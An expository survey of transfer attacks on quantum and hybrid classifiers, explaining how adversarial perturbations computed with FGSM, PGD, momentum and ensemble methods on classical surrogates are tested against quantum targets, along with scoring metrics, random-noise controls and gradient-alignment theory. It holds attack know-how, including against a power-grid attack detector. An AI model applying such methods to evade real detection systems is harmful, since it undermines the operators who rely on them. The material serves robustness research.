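# Transfer attacks on quantum and hybrid classifiers using classical surrogate models

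## Quantum classifiers and adversarial examples

A quantum classifier is a machine-learning model that uses a quantum circuit to sort inputs, such as images or sensor readings, into classes. Like ordinary neural networks, quantum classifiers make mistakes on inputs that someone has deliberately altered by a small amount. An attacker who can inspect the classifier can calculate a harmful alteration directly. Without that access, an attacker may train a classical model on similar data, find an alteration that fools it, and send the altered input to the quantum classifier in the hope that it fails too. Researchers call this a transfer attack. The quantum classifier is the target model, and the classical model is the surrogate model.

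### From an image to a class

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. Two complex numbers, called amplitudes, describe its state $|\psi\rangle = \alpha|0\rangle + \beta|1\rangle$, where $|\alpha|^2 + |\beta|^2 = 1$. A register of $n$ qubits has $2^n$ amplitudes, one for every string of $n$ bits, so ten qubits have 1,024. A gate changes the amplitudes reversibly and keeps the sum of their squared magnitudes equal to one. Some gates rotate a single qubit by a chosen angle. Others act on two qubits and can entangle them, so that the state of the pair can't be captured by describing each qubit separately. Measuring a qubit gives 0 with probability $|\alpha|^2$ and 1 with probability $|\beta|^2$. Measurement also destroys the state, so estimating these probabilities requires preparing and measuring the same state many times.

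A variational quantum classifier (VQC, or QVC in some papers) is a circuit with trainable gates whose measured output gives the class. In *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning*, an early study of attacks on such circuits, Lu, Duan and Deng (2020) classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28×28-pixel grayscale images. They shrank each image to 16×16, rescaled the 256 pixel values so that their squares summed to one, and used them as the amplitudes of an eight-qubit state. They added a ninth qubit, always in the same starting state, for the output. The trainable part of the circuit has ten layers in the version that separates ones from nines. Each layer rotates every qubit by three adjustable angles and then entangles the qubits with a series of two-qubit gates. Measuring the ninth qubit gives a probability for each digit, and the more probable digit is the prediction.

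Krumtünger, Sevior and Usman (2026), in *Feature-level analysis and adversarial transfer in rotationally equivariant quantum machine learning*, reduce the whole procedure to one score for each class $j$:

$$s_j(x) = \langle\psi(x)|\,U_\theta^\dagger M_j U_\theta\,|\psi(x)\rangle$$

Here $|\psi(x)\rangle$ is the quantum state that encodes the input $x$, $U_\theta$ is the stack of trainable layers with angles $\theta$, and $M_j$ is the measurement for class $j$. The symbols to the left of $M_j$ are the conjugate transposes of those to its right. The full expression is the average result of the measurement, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest average. During training, a classical computer adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss, a number that is large when the classifier gives the correct class a low probability. The two-digit classifier of Lu and colleagues reached 98% accuracy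 on test images, and a 40-layer version for the digits 1, 3, 7 and 9 reached 91.6%.

### Loading the data

Studies differ considerably in how they encode the input. The method just described, amplitude encoding, needs very few qubits. West, Erfani and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Adversarially Robust Quantum Machine Learning at Scale*, used it on full-size images. A 28×28 image has 784 pixels and fits in 10 qubits, because $2^{10}$ is 1,024 and zeros can fill the spare places. A 32×32 color image, with three values per pixel, fits in 12. The rescaling discards overall brightness, so an image and a copy with every pixel value halved produce the same state. A larger drawback is that preparing the state on a real device generally takes a circuit whose depth grows in proportion to the number of features. Wendlinger, Tscharke and Debus (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Adversarial Robustness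 for Quantum and Classical Machine Learning*, judged this not yet feasible on hardware for large inputs.

Angle encoding is simpler. Each feature sets the rotation angle of a qubit, which *SoK* (Nowmi, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) notes takes at least one qubit per feature. The same 28×28 image would need 784 qubits, far too many to simulate in full on a classical computer. Researchers can reduce the number of features beforehand. For example, in *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection*, Islam and Shihavuddin (2026) compressed 128 channels of power-grid data into eight features for their attack experiments.

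Re-upload encoding also uses rotation angles but spreads the features along the circuit, so a few qubits receive new data repeatedly. The re-upload classifier of Wendlinger and colleagues has 8 qubits and 32 layers, with three angles per qubit in each layer, for a total of 768 angles. This is enough to load each of the 256 pixels of a 16×16 image three times. Each angle is a pixel value times a trainable weight plus a trainable offset, which gives the model 1,536 trainable parameters. The same gates load the data and contain the trainable parameters, whereas an amplitude-encoded circuit receives its data once, at the start.

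### Kernel machines and hybrids

A quantum-kernel support vector machine (QSVM) is a quantum classifier but not a VQC. It adapts the support vector machine, a classical method that compares a new input with stored training examples and lets each example count towards its own class, with a weight fixed in training. In a QSVM, a quantum circuit makes the comparison. It encodes both inputs as states and, in the common version, estimates their overlap $|\langle\psi(x)|\psi(x')\rangle|^2$, which is 1 for identical states and 0 for states that a measurement can tell apart perfectly. A classical computer does the rest, including choosing the weights.

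In a hybrid model, classical network layers and a quantum circuit both process the input. One example is the quantum multilayer perceptron that Nowmi and colleagues tested. Measuring its circuit gives a number between −1 and 1 for each qubit, and a classical fully connected layer converts those numbers into a class. *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey by Razavi-Far, Meymani and colleagues (2026), uses "hybrid" more broadly for any arrangement in which a classical optimizer trains a quantum circuit, which includes nearly every VQC. The narrower meaning is more useful for studying attacks because it covers only models in which an altered input has to act through classical and quantum parts together.

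### Adversarial examples and how to compute them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the phenomenon to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen changes to the text of an email could get it past a linear spam filter. It drew wide attention a decade later, when researchers discovered that changes too small for people to see could fool deep networks for image recognition.

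Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple explanation of why such small changes are enough. Suppose a model multiplies each of $n$ features by a weight and adds up the results. If every feature shifts by a small amount $\varepsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum rises by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. For a 784-pixel image and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the sum rises by about 78 times the average size of a weight, although no pixel changes by more than 0.1. Random noise of the same size has no such effect, because its contributions mostly cancel.

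Quantum classifiers are also much more vulnerable to chosen disturbances than to random ones. Lu and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a 20-layer VQC on ones and nines to zero with five small steps of a gradient-based attack, whereas random noise on the qubits lowered accuracy only roughly in proportion to its strength. The comparison is a little uneven because the attack altered the inputs while the noise affected the qubits. *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) summarizes a closer comparison by Catak, Seo and Cali, who made both gradient-guided and random changes to the inputs of a two-qubit VQC. The gradient-guided changes succeeded far more often.

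The perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, is the largest change that the attacker may make to any one feature, so a perturbation $\delta$ must satisfy $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. The same $\varepsilon$ can be a large or small change, depending on the scale of the data. For pixel values between 0 and 1, Wendlinger and Tscharke (2024) describe the bound as typically below 0.1 in their tutorial, *Adversarial attacks and robustness for quantum machine learning*. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed 0.25 on MNIST, reasoning that its pixels are nearly all black or white and people can still read the digits. Islam and Shihavuddin measure $\varepsilon$ in standard deviations of their compressed features, so their 0.1 is not directly comparable to a pixel budget of 0.1.

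Two methods of computing a perturbation recur throughout the literature. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $y$ its correct class, $\theta$ the trained parameters of the model, and $L$ the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ contains one number per feature, the rate at which the loss rises as that feature increases. The sign function keeps only whether each number is positive or negative, so every feature with a nonzero gradient moves by the full budget in the direction that makes the correct answer less likely. Training also uses gradients, but it keeps the input fixed and changes the parameters to lower the loss.

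Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\varepsilon(x)}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The index $t$ counts the steps and $\alpha$ is the step size. $B_\varepsilon(x)$ is the set of inputs within the budget of the original, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any feature that exceeds the budget back to the edge of that set. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget; without the random start, it is the basic iterative method, which produced the five-step result above. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images. The final losses for each image were close together, so they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients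 would do much better. Their evidence comes from classical networks, though PGD is now a standard attack on quantum ones too.

Wendlinger and Tscharke trained a simulated eight-qubit re-upload classifier on 16×16 images of four simple symbols, and it classified 98% of held-out images correctly. An attack using ten steps of size 0.01, within a perturbation budget of 0.1, cut its accuracy to about 10%. Random guessing among four classes would score 25%, so the attack was steering the classifier towards wrong answers. A person could still read the attacked symbols easily.

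### What the attacker can see

Both formulas require a model's gradient, and attackers differ in which model's gradient they can get. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target's parameters and differentiates the target itself. Biggio and Roli treat this as the worst-case test of a model's security.

Other attackers can only send inputs to the target and read its outputs. In such a query attack, the attacker may estimate the gradient from changes in the target's scores, or try small alterations one after another and keep those that help. The attack's power depends on whether the target returns a full set of class scores or only a label, and on how many queries the attacker may make. Islam and Shihavuddin allowed about 600 queries per input in most of their tests.

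Krumtünger and colleagues describe the attacker with the least access, who knows nothing of the target's parameters, loss or gradients and may not query it, but has data from the same distribution as the target's training data. This attacker must rely on a surrogate. The attacker trains a classical model on those data, runs FGSM or PGD on it, and passes the resulting adversarial examples to the quantum target unchanged. The surrogate can be classical because the attack alters the input before the quantum encoding, when it is still an ordinary list of numbers. Lu and colleagues considered this case worth studying because some attackers may have only classical computers.

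An attacker can also combine these kinds of access. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) used a classifier's outputs to label synthetic inputs, trained a surrogate on the labeled inputs, and crafted adversarial examples against the surrogate. A network hosted online by MetaMind misclassified 84% of those examples.

Papers commonly describe both query and transfer attacks as "black-box", and the label hides large differences in what the attacker holds. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 such attacks on classical image classifiers and found assumptions that ranged from no access to the target at all to unlimited queries, and from unrelated data to the target's own training set. The quantum literature is no tidier. *A hardware efficient quantum residual neural network without post-selection* (2026) calls an attack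 black-box when the examples come from a classical network, while Razavi-Far and colleagues define a black-box attacker as one who can only query the model and then name the transfer attack as the main technique. Similar set-ups also go by different names:

| Source | Name for the attack | Queries to the target | Data behind the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | black-box | yes, labels only | synthetic inputs with the target's labels |
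| Lu and colleagues | black-box | none | original MNIST training images |
| West and colleagues | black-box | none | same image collections as the target |
| Biggio and Roli | gray-box | possible, to label data | data from a similar source |
| Islam and Shihavuddin | gray-box | none | the target's own training data and preprocessing |

The data column matters for interpreting results because, according to Suya and colleagues, attacks can become much less successful when the attacker's data no longer closely match the target's. A surrogate that shares the target's training set represents a well-informed attacker, so its successes may overstate what an outsider could do. If its attacks fail, that is stronger evidence of robustness than the term "black-box" implies.

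### Targets that researchers can open

Most of the quantum classifiers in this literature are small, and researchers simulate them on classical computers. Lu and colleagues shrank their images to allow this. The full-size images of West and colleagues needed no more than 12 qubits, or 4,096 amplitudes, which an ordinary computer can easily store. On a quantum processor, computing gradients requires repeated measurements. To learn how an output depends on one gate angle, the experimenter runs the circuit with that angle shifted by $\pi/2$ in each direction and takes half the difference between the two outputs. In a simulation, software can differentiate through the circuit much as it does through a neural network.

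Researchers can therefore compute white-box attacks on nearly all of these targets, and they sometimes do so even in hardware studies. *An End-to-End Multi-Stage Kill-Chain Attack on Quantum Neural Networks* (2026), a study on a trapped-ion machine, computes PGD examples in an ideal simulation of the target circuit, raising the budget in steps of 0.1 until the prediction changes. It uses no surrogate, so that any later discrepancy would come from the hardware.

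In a typical transfer experiment, the imagined attacker cannot see inside the target model, but the experimenter can, and could check how much more damage an attack using the target's own gradients would do. That check is important because a quantum classifier can survive a transferred attack either because it is hard to fool or because the classical surrogate supplied the wrong perturbation. Do perturbations computed on classical models fool quantum ones, and what does the answer show about robustness?

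## How a transfer attack is built and measured

The measured strength of a transfer attack depends on how the attacker trains the surrogate and computes the perturbation, whether the target resizes or rescales the perturbed input before encoding it, and how researchers count successes. Two experiments on the same quantum classifier can therefore lead to different conclusions.

### Training the surrogate

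Lu and colleagues and West and colleagues trained their surrogates without querying the target. Such a surrogate resembles the target only to the extent that models trained on similar data make similar decisions.

An attacker who can query the target can instead train the surrogate to imitate it. Razavi-Far and colleagues describe this version for a quantum classifier that a company offers as an online service. The attacker sends $M$ inputs, records the answers and trains a classical model to reproduce them. For classical inputs $x_i$, the surrogate loss is

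$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{surr}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \ell\big(f_{\text{surr}}(x_i),\, f_{\text{target}}(x_i)\big)$$

where $f_{\text{surr}}(x_i)$ is the surrogate's prediction, $f_{\text{target}}(x_i)$ is the label that the target returned, and $\ell$ is an ordinary classification loss. Training without queries uses the same formula with the true label in place of the target's answer. A query-trained surrogate therefore learns the target's mistakes along with its correct answers. That suits the attacker, who wants to know where the target's decisions change. The price is the queries themselves, and saving on them can make the surrogate less accurate.

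The query-trained surrogate goes back to Papernot and colleagues, whose attack on MetaMind's network needed very little real data. They found that a surrogate learned nothing useful from random-noise images labeled by the target. So they began with a small set of realistic images, asked the target to label them, trained the surrogate, and then made a new image from each existing one:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x F_{c}(x)\big)$$

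Here $c$ is the class that the target assigned to $x$, $F_c$ is the surrogate's score for that class, and the step size $\lambda$ was 0.1. The formula resembles FGSM, but it is used to produce training data. It moves each image in a direction where the surrogate's output changes quickly, because additional labels are most useful there. The target labels the new images, the surrogate is retrained, and the training set doubles with each round.

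In one run, the researchers drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad and doubled the set six times to get 6,400 images. The surrogate trained on them classified only 67% of MNIST test images correctly, against about 95% for MetaMind's network on its own validation images. MetaMind's network still misclassified 79% of the FGSM examples computed on that surrogate with a budget of 0.3. When the researchers started from 150 real MNIST images instead, the surrogate reached 81% accuracy and MetaMind's network misclassified 84% of the examples, the rate mentioned earlier.

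Accuracy was also a poor predictor of transfer in a test with traffic signs, where a surrogate with 60% accuracy transferred about as well as, or better than, two with 71%. Papernot and colleagues concluded that the surrogate's architecture matters little too, but their results leave this uncertain. Nine architectures produced transfer rates from 43% to 76% against the same digit classifier. The best one was a copy of the target's own architecture, and the largest drop came from removing all convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image. But logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, fooled models hosted by Amazon and Google on 96% and 89% of examples. A classical network can't copy the architecture of a VQC, so an attacker with a classical surrogate can't use the matching architecture that transferred best in these tests.

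### Perturbations that carry over

PGD is generally stronger than FGSM against the model that supplies the gradients, but its extra steps can make it weaker against a different model. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) compared the two approaches on 1,000 photographs from the 1,000-class ImageNet collection, allowing each pixel to change by up to 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. They computed perturbations on a surrogate, Inception v3, and tested them on a target, Inception v4. A single FGSM step fooled the surrogate on 72.3% of the images and the target on 28.2%. Ten smaller steps fooled the surrogate on every image but the target on only 22.8%. The iterative attack transferred worse in ten of the twelve pairs of normally trained networks.

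Their explanation is a kind of overfitting: with repeated steps, the perturbation comes to exploit peculiarities of the surrogate that other models lack. As a remedy, they let each step depend on the earlier gradients as well as the current one:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The running total $g$ starts at zero, and $\mu$ sets how much of it carries over to each step. Dividing each new gradient by the sum of its entries' absolute values keeps one steep step from dominating the total. With $\mu = 0$, this is the ordinary iterative attack. The attack transferred best at about $\mu = 1$, where all past gradients count equally. The momentum attack still fooled Inception v3 every time and raised the success rate on Inception v4 to 48.8%.

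As the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ grew, iterative attacks soon reached 100% success on the surrogate, while success on a second network kept rising roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon$. A test at a single small budget can therefore make a target look resistant when a somewhat larger change would fool it.

Using several surrogates at once helps even more. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, reasoned that an image that fools several models is more likely to fool another. With one surrogate, their optimized attack left the other four networks in the study with between 5% and 39% accuracy. With four surrogates, the remaining network had at most 6% accuracy, even though the perturbations were smaller. Dong and colleagues combined surrogates by averaging their logits, the raw class scores that a network converts into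 probabilities, and ran the momentum attack on the average. With three surrogates, the attack fooled Inception v3 on 87.9% of the images, compared with 69.8% for the best single surrogate.

All these figures count any wrong answer as a success. Steering the target towards a particular wrong class is much harder. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, at most 4% of such attempts transferred from a single surrogate, and between 11% and 46% from four surrogates with somewhat larger perturbations. Many quantum classifiers have only two classes, so any error gives the attacker the wrong class they wanted.

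### Adversarially trained surrogates

Adversarial training, a defense in which a model learns from correctly labeled adversarial examples, makes a model harder to fool but can also make it a better surrogate. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 image networks and compared them with standard versions. For the transfer test, they used four small networks as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. The attack used momentum and averaged each gradient over 20 copies of the image, ranging from nearly black to full brightness. They tested it on 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a perturbation budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale.

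Each row of the table gives average accuracy over 32 surrogate–target pairs. The clean figures and the drops are averages calculated from Awad and colleagues' results for individual models.

| Surrogates | Targets | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | standard | 78.3% | 32.9% | 45 |
| standard | adversarially trained | 64.3% | 48.1% | 16 |
| adversarially trained | standard | 78.3% | 26.6% | 52 |
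| adversarially trained | adversarially trained | 64.3% | 13.2% | 51 |

Attacks from adversarially trained surrogates lowered accuracy more than attacks from standard surrogates, for both standard and adversarially trained targets. The difference was largest for the adversarially trained targets, which lost only 16 points to attacks from standard surrogates. When the surrogate was adversarially trained, both kinds of target lost about the same amount, but the adversarially trained targets ended with the lowest accuracy because they had started 14 points lower. Awad and colleagues call transfer between two adversarially trained models the strongest case because of that final accuracy. Adversarial training had also prepared these targets for changes of at most 2, an eighth of the attack's budget.

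Standard surrogates sometimes did better than adversarially trained ones when the surrogate and target had similar architectures. Attacks built on a standard DenseNet121 reduced the accuracy of the larger DenseNet201 to 8.5%, while those built on an adversarially trained DenseNet121 reduced it to 12.0%. The study tested only classical targets, so its results are a reason to try adversarially trained surrogates on quantum classifiers, but they don't show how well the attacks would transfer.

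The choice of surrogate can substantially change a benchmark's result. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) treats a transfer attack as a game in which the attacker picks both an attack and a surrogate. Allowing defended surrogates as well as undefended ones multiplied the expected loss of accuracy by 3.73 on CIFAR10, a collection of small color images, and by 2.15 on ImageNet. Attacks from a single standard network are therefore a fairly weak test of a quantum classifier's robustness.

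### From the changed input to the quantum state

The perturbation that reaches the quantum circuit may differ from the one the attacker computed. Software clips pixel values to an allowed range, so a step that would brighten a white pixel has no effect. Image files also usually store whole numbers, so saving an image rounds its pixel values. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, therefore recommends saving adversarial examples as ordinary image files before testing them. Rounding matters little for a perturbation budget of 16 out of 255, but it can erase changes smaller than half a level.

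Rescaling pixels can change what $\varepsilon$ means. Awad and colleagues found that some networks in a standard software library take pixels between 0 and 255, while others need the user to rescale them to between −1 and 1 first. A change of 1 on the second scale equals a change of about 128 on the first. They built the rescaling into every network that lacked it, so that a given $\varepsilon$ allowed the same change to the image for every network.

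Amplitude encoding rescales each input by its own length. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the vector that enters the circuit is approximately

$$\frac{x+\delta}{\|x+\delta\|} \approx \frac{x}{\|x\|} + \frac{1}{\|x\|}\left(\delta - \frac{x\cdot\delta}{\|x\|^2}\,x\right)$$

The subtraction removes the part of the perturbation that only brightens or dims the whole image. The rest is divided by the length of the original vector, so the same pixel changes generally disturb a faint image more than a bright one. An attack built on a classical surrogate trained on unnormalized images may use some of its perturbation budget to change overall brightness, which is not part of the quantum target's input.

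Reducing the number of features can remove more of the perturbation. If the target shrinks images by averaging each block of four pixels, a perturbation that raises two pixels in a block by $\varepsilon$ and lowers the other two by $\varepsilon$ disappears completely. An attack computed on a surrogate trained on full-size images can produce this pattern. An attacker who knows about the shrinking can put the same step in front of the surrogate and differentiate through it.

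Islam and Shihavuddin avoid this loss by perturbing the eight compressed features directly. This makes the attack less realistic, because a change to those features corresponds to coordinated changes in all 128 original channels, including status flags that cannot take fractional values. A real system may also check inputs before they reach the classifier. On two simulated power grids in the same study, the standard test for bad measurements flagged every row perturbed without regard to the physics of power flow, even when the perturbation was only random noise.

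### Scoring the attack

The most common measure is the accuracy drop, which is the target's accuracy on clean inputs minus its accuracy on the attacked versions. Retention is the accuracy on attacked inputs divided by the accuracy on clean ones. Islam and Shihavuddin calculate retention from macro-F1 instead of accuracy. Macro-F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into a score for each class, then averages those scores with equal weight.

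Another approach counts only inputs that both the surrogate and the target classify correctly before the attack. The success rate is then the share of these inputs that the target misclassifies after the attack. Liu and colleagues went further and used only images that every normally trained network in the comparison classified correctly, as did Dong and colleagues. Papernot and colleagues counted every misclassified adversarial example, so their 84% probably includes a few images that MetaMind's network would have misclassified without an attack.

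These measures can disagree about which model is more robust. Suppose a researcher attacks a quantum target and a classical target with the same 100 images, all computed on one surrogate. The counts in this example are invented:

| | Quantum target | Classical target |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 60 | 95 |
| Correct after the attack | 36 | 65 |
| Accuracy drop | 24 points | 30 points |
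| Retention | 60% | 68% |
| Correct before the attack, surrogate also correct | 55 | 88 |
| Of these, wrong after the attack | 25 (45%) | 30 (34%) |

The quantum model looks more robust when measured by accuracy drop, but less robust when measured by retention or by attack success on jointly correct images. It lost fewer correct answers mainly because it had fewer before the attack. The accuracy drop is also a net figure. The net loss of 24 correct answers could include two errors beyond the 25 in the last row, offset by three answers that the attack accidentally corrected.

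Retention has its own weakness when a model's clean score is close to chance. With two equally common classes, guessing would score about 50 out of 100, so the quantum target in the example could drop to guessing and still retain 83% of its clean score. In Islam and Shihavuddin's main experiment, pure guessing corresponds to a retention of 0.89 for the QSVM. Interpreting a retention figure therefore requires both the clean score and the chance level.

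To compare many models, researchers arrange the results in a source-by-target matrix. Each row is a model used to compute perturbations, and each column is a model they were tested on. The diagonal shows the white-box attacks, and the other cells show the transfers. Liu and colleagues' matrix shows that transfer can be asymmetric. Attacks computed on the network ResNet-152 left GoogLeNet with 11% accuracy, whereas attacks computed on GoogLeNet left ResNet-152 with 39%.

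The transfer ratio reduces such a pair to one number:

$$R = \frac{\text{damage to the target from attacks computed on the surrogate}}{\text{damage to the surrogate from attacks computed on the target}}$$

Both networks began at 100% accuracy on the selected images, so the ratio for ResNet-152 as surrogate and GoogLeNet as target is 89/61, or about 1.5. Islam and Shihavuddin calculate the ratio for a classical network and a VQC, where a value above 1 means the attack harmed the VQC more. A badly fitted surrogate can produce a value above 1, so the ratio alone does not show that quantum models are weaker.

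### Why random noise is a necessary control

A target may fail on a transferred example just because it is unstable. To check for this, researchers can add random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbation to the same inputs, then preprocess and score them in the same way. The noise contains no information from the surrogate, so only failures beyond those caused by noise count as evidence of transfer.

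Liu and colleagues ran this control on their five classical networks. The networks were 67% to 86% accurate under Gaussian noise about as large as the single-surrogate perturbations and 5% to 39% accurate under the transferred attacks, so noise accounted for only a minor part of the drop in accuracy.

A quantum classifier can be far less stable. Islam and Shihavuddin added random noise of up to half a standard deviation per feature to 100 test inputs, which changed 45% of the QSVM's predictions, compared with 24% for a similar classical support vector machine. An attack that changed 45% of the QSVM's predictions at this budget would therefore not be evidence of transfer, because random noise has the same effect. Changed predictions also aren't always errors. In a two-class task, a wrong prediction that changes becomes right, so a large share of predictions can change while accuracy stays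 nearly the same.

The noise must also match the attack in both the largest change to any feature and the overall length of the perturbation. FGSM moves nearly every feature by the full $\varepsilon$. Noise drawn uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ obeys the same limit, but its average squared change per feature is $\varepsilon^2/3$, so its overall length is typically only about 58% as great. Moving each feature up or down at random by exactly $\varepsilon$ gives a fairer comparison. The attack and the control then differ only in the signs of the changes, so any extra damage from the attack must come from directions in the surrogate's gradient that also matter to the target.

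## Why a perturbation can fool a second model

FGSM moves each feature up or down according to the sign of the surrogate's gradient. The attack transfers when enough of those moves also raise the target's loss. The number needed depends on how sensitive the target is to each feature and how close the input already is to being misclassified.

### The first-order condition

Let $g$ be the gradient of the target's loss at the clean input and $\hat g$ the gradient of the surrogate's loss at the same input. The surrogate supplies the perturbation $\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\hat g)$. If the step is small, the target's loss changes by about

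$$g \cdot \delta = \varepsilon \sum_i g_i \operatorname{sign}(\hat g_i)$$

Feature $i$ contributes $+\varepsilon|g_i|$ if the two gradients agree on its sign and $-\varepsilon|g_i|$ if they disagree. An attacker with the target's own gradient would get every sign right and raise the loss by $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. To first order, no other perturbation within the budget can do better. Dividing the transferred effect by this maximum gives a measure of gradient alignment:

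$$A = \frac{\sum_i g_i \operatorname{sign}(\hat g_i)}{\sum_i |g_i|}$$

The ratio $A$ is 1 when all the signs agree and −1 when they all disagree. At −1, the attack makes the target more confident in the right answer. Features that barely change the target's output have little effect on $A$. If the features with matching signs account for 60% of the total in the denominator, $A$ is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

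Even an alignment of $A = 0.2$ can be plenty for an image. With 784 pixels and a budget of 0.1, a transferred step with this alignment raises the loss by about 16 times the average size of a gradient entry, while random signs typically change it by only about 3 times that size, in either direction. With eight features, as in the power-grid experiments of Islam and Shihavuddin, random signs typically give an $A$ of about 0.35 above or below zero, so a modest alignment on a single input could easily be due to chance.

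A higher loss doesn't always change the prediction. Suppose a two-class model predicts the correct class whenever its score is positive. If the clean score is $s$ and the absolute values of the entries in the score's gradient sum to $G$, the transferred attack changes the prediction when, approximately, $\varepsilon A G > s$. A larger budget $\varepsilon$, a more sensitive target (larger $G$) or an input that the target barely classifies correctly (smaller $s$) can therefore offset low alignment $A$.

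### A one-qubit example

Suppose the target has one qubit and two features. The circuit starts the qubit in $|0\rangle$, rotates it by $w_1x_1$ and then by $w_2x_2$ about the same axis, and measures it, counting 0 as +1 and 1 as −1. The average result is $\cos(w \cdot x)$, and the target predicts class A when this average is positive. Let $w = (1.0, 0.5)$, $x = (1.0, 0.8)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The clean output is $\cos 1.4 = 0.17$, so the target correctly predicts class A.

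The attacker can't see this circuit and fits a linear surrogate, also with positive outputs for class A. Two possible surrogates classify the clean input correctly, with almost the same score:

| | Aligned surrogate | Misaligned surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | $1.6 - 0.9x_1 - 0.7x_2$ | $1.25 - 1.2x_1 + 0.1x_2$ |
| Surrogate's clean output | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| FGSM perturbation | (+0.2, +0.2) | (+0.2, −0.2) |
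| Surrogate's output after the attack | −0.18 | −0.13 |
| Target's output after the attack | $\cos 1.7 = -0.13$ | $\cos 1.5 = 0.07$ |
| Alignment ratio $A$ | 1 | 1/3 |

Both attacks succeed on the surrogate that produced them, but only the one from the aligned surrogate fools the target. The misaligned surrogate has the wrong sign for $x_2$, so its two changes turn the qubit by 0.2 and −0.1 radians. The net rotation is 0.1 radians, a third of the 0.3 from the white-box attack. Crossing into class B takes about 0.17 radians, which requires an alignment of at least 0.57 at this budget.

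The misaligned surrogate would also succeed with a larger budget of about $\varepsilon = 0.34$, compared with 0.11 for the aligned surrogate or a white-box attack.

The wrong sign matters so much because FGSM discards the size of each gradient entry. The misaligned surrogate gives $x_2$ a weight of only 0.1, but FGSM still moves that feature by the full 0.2. The angle between the two models' gradients is fairly small, with a cosine of 0.85. A perturbation of the same overall length along the misaligned surrogate's gradient would turn the qubit by 0.27 radians and fool the target, though it would move $x_1$ by 0.28, more than the budget allows. A high cosine between gradients therefore doesn't guarantee that a sign-based attack will transfer.

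The approximation works here because the step is small for this circuit. For the white-box step, it predicts an output of −0.126, and the exact value is −0.129. If the weights were ten times as large, the same step would turn the qubit by 3 radians, nearly half a revolution, and the gradient at the start would be little help in predicting where the qubit ended up. A small Lipschitz bound rules out such behavior because it limits how fast the model's output can change anywhere.

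### Simple surrogates and sensitive targets

In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derived the corresponding result for perturbations limited by their overall length. The best direction is then the gradient, and the ratio of transferred to white-box damage is the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients. They also highlighted the size of the target's gradient, which limits what any attack can achieve, and the variability of the surrogate's loss. This variability is how much the loss at a given point changes when the surrogate is trained on a different sample of data.

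One test of these ideas used MNIST images of eights and nines. The target and the surrogate each trained on 5,900 images, with none in common, and the attacker made no queries. The test covered several kinds of classifier, including logistic regression, support vector machines and small neural networks. Each had a simple and a complex version, which differed mostly in the strength of regularization, a penalty that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. The complex versions had larger gradients and were easier to fool as targets. The simple versions were better surrogates on average, even when they trained on only a fifth of the data. A complex surrogate's loss has many local maxima that depend on its training sample, and an attack can climb toward one that the target's loss doesn't have.

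Across pairs of models, gradient alignment also correlated with the ratio of the target's error under transferred attack to its error under white-box attack. A second experiment, on Android malware, confirmed the main findings. However, all the targets were classical, and Demontis and colleagues warn against comparing complexity or gradient size between different kinds of model. The logistic classifier with the largest gradients was not the easiest to fool, and a VQC with smaller gradients than a convolutional network isn't necessarily more robust.

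The one test of this idea that involved quantum targets found no such relationship. Islam and Shihavuddin measured the cosine between transferred perturbations and the target's own gradient. It averaged 0.40 for attacks from a classical network on a VQC and 0.36 for the reverse, compared with about zero for random perturbations. Across all pairs of different models, alignment did not correlate significantly with the damage done (rank correlation 0.20, $p = 0.70$). But two source models and four targets gave only six such pairs, too few to detect anything but a very strong relationship. Islam and Shihavuddin came to see the result as an early sign that the uneven damage they were trying to explain came from a poorly fitted surrogate rather than from any difference in direction.

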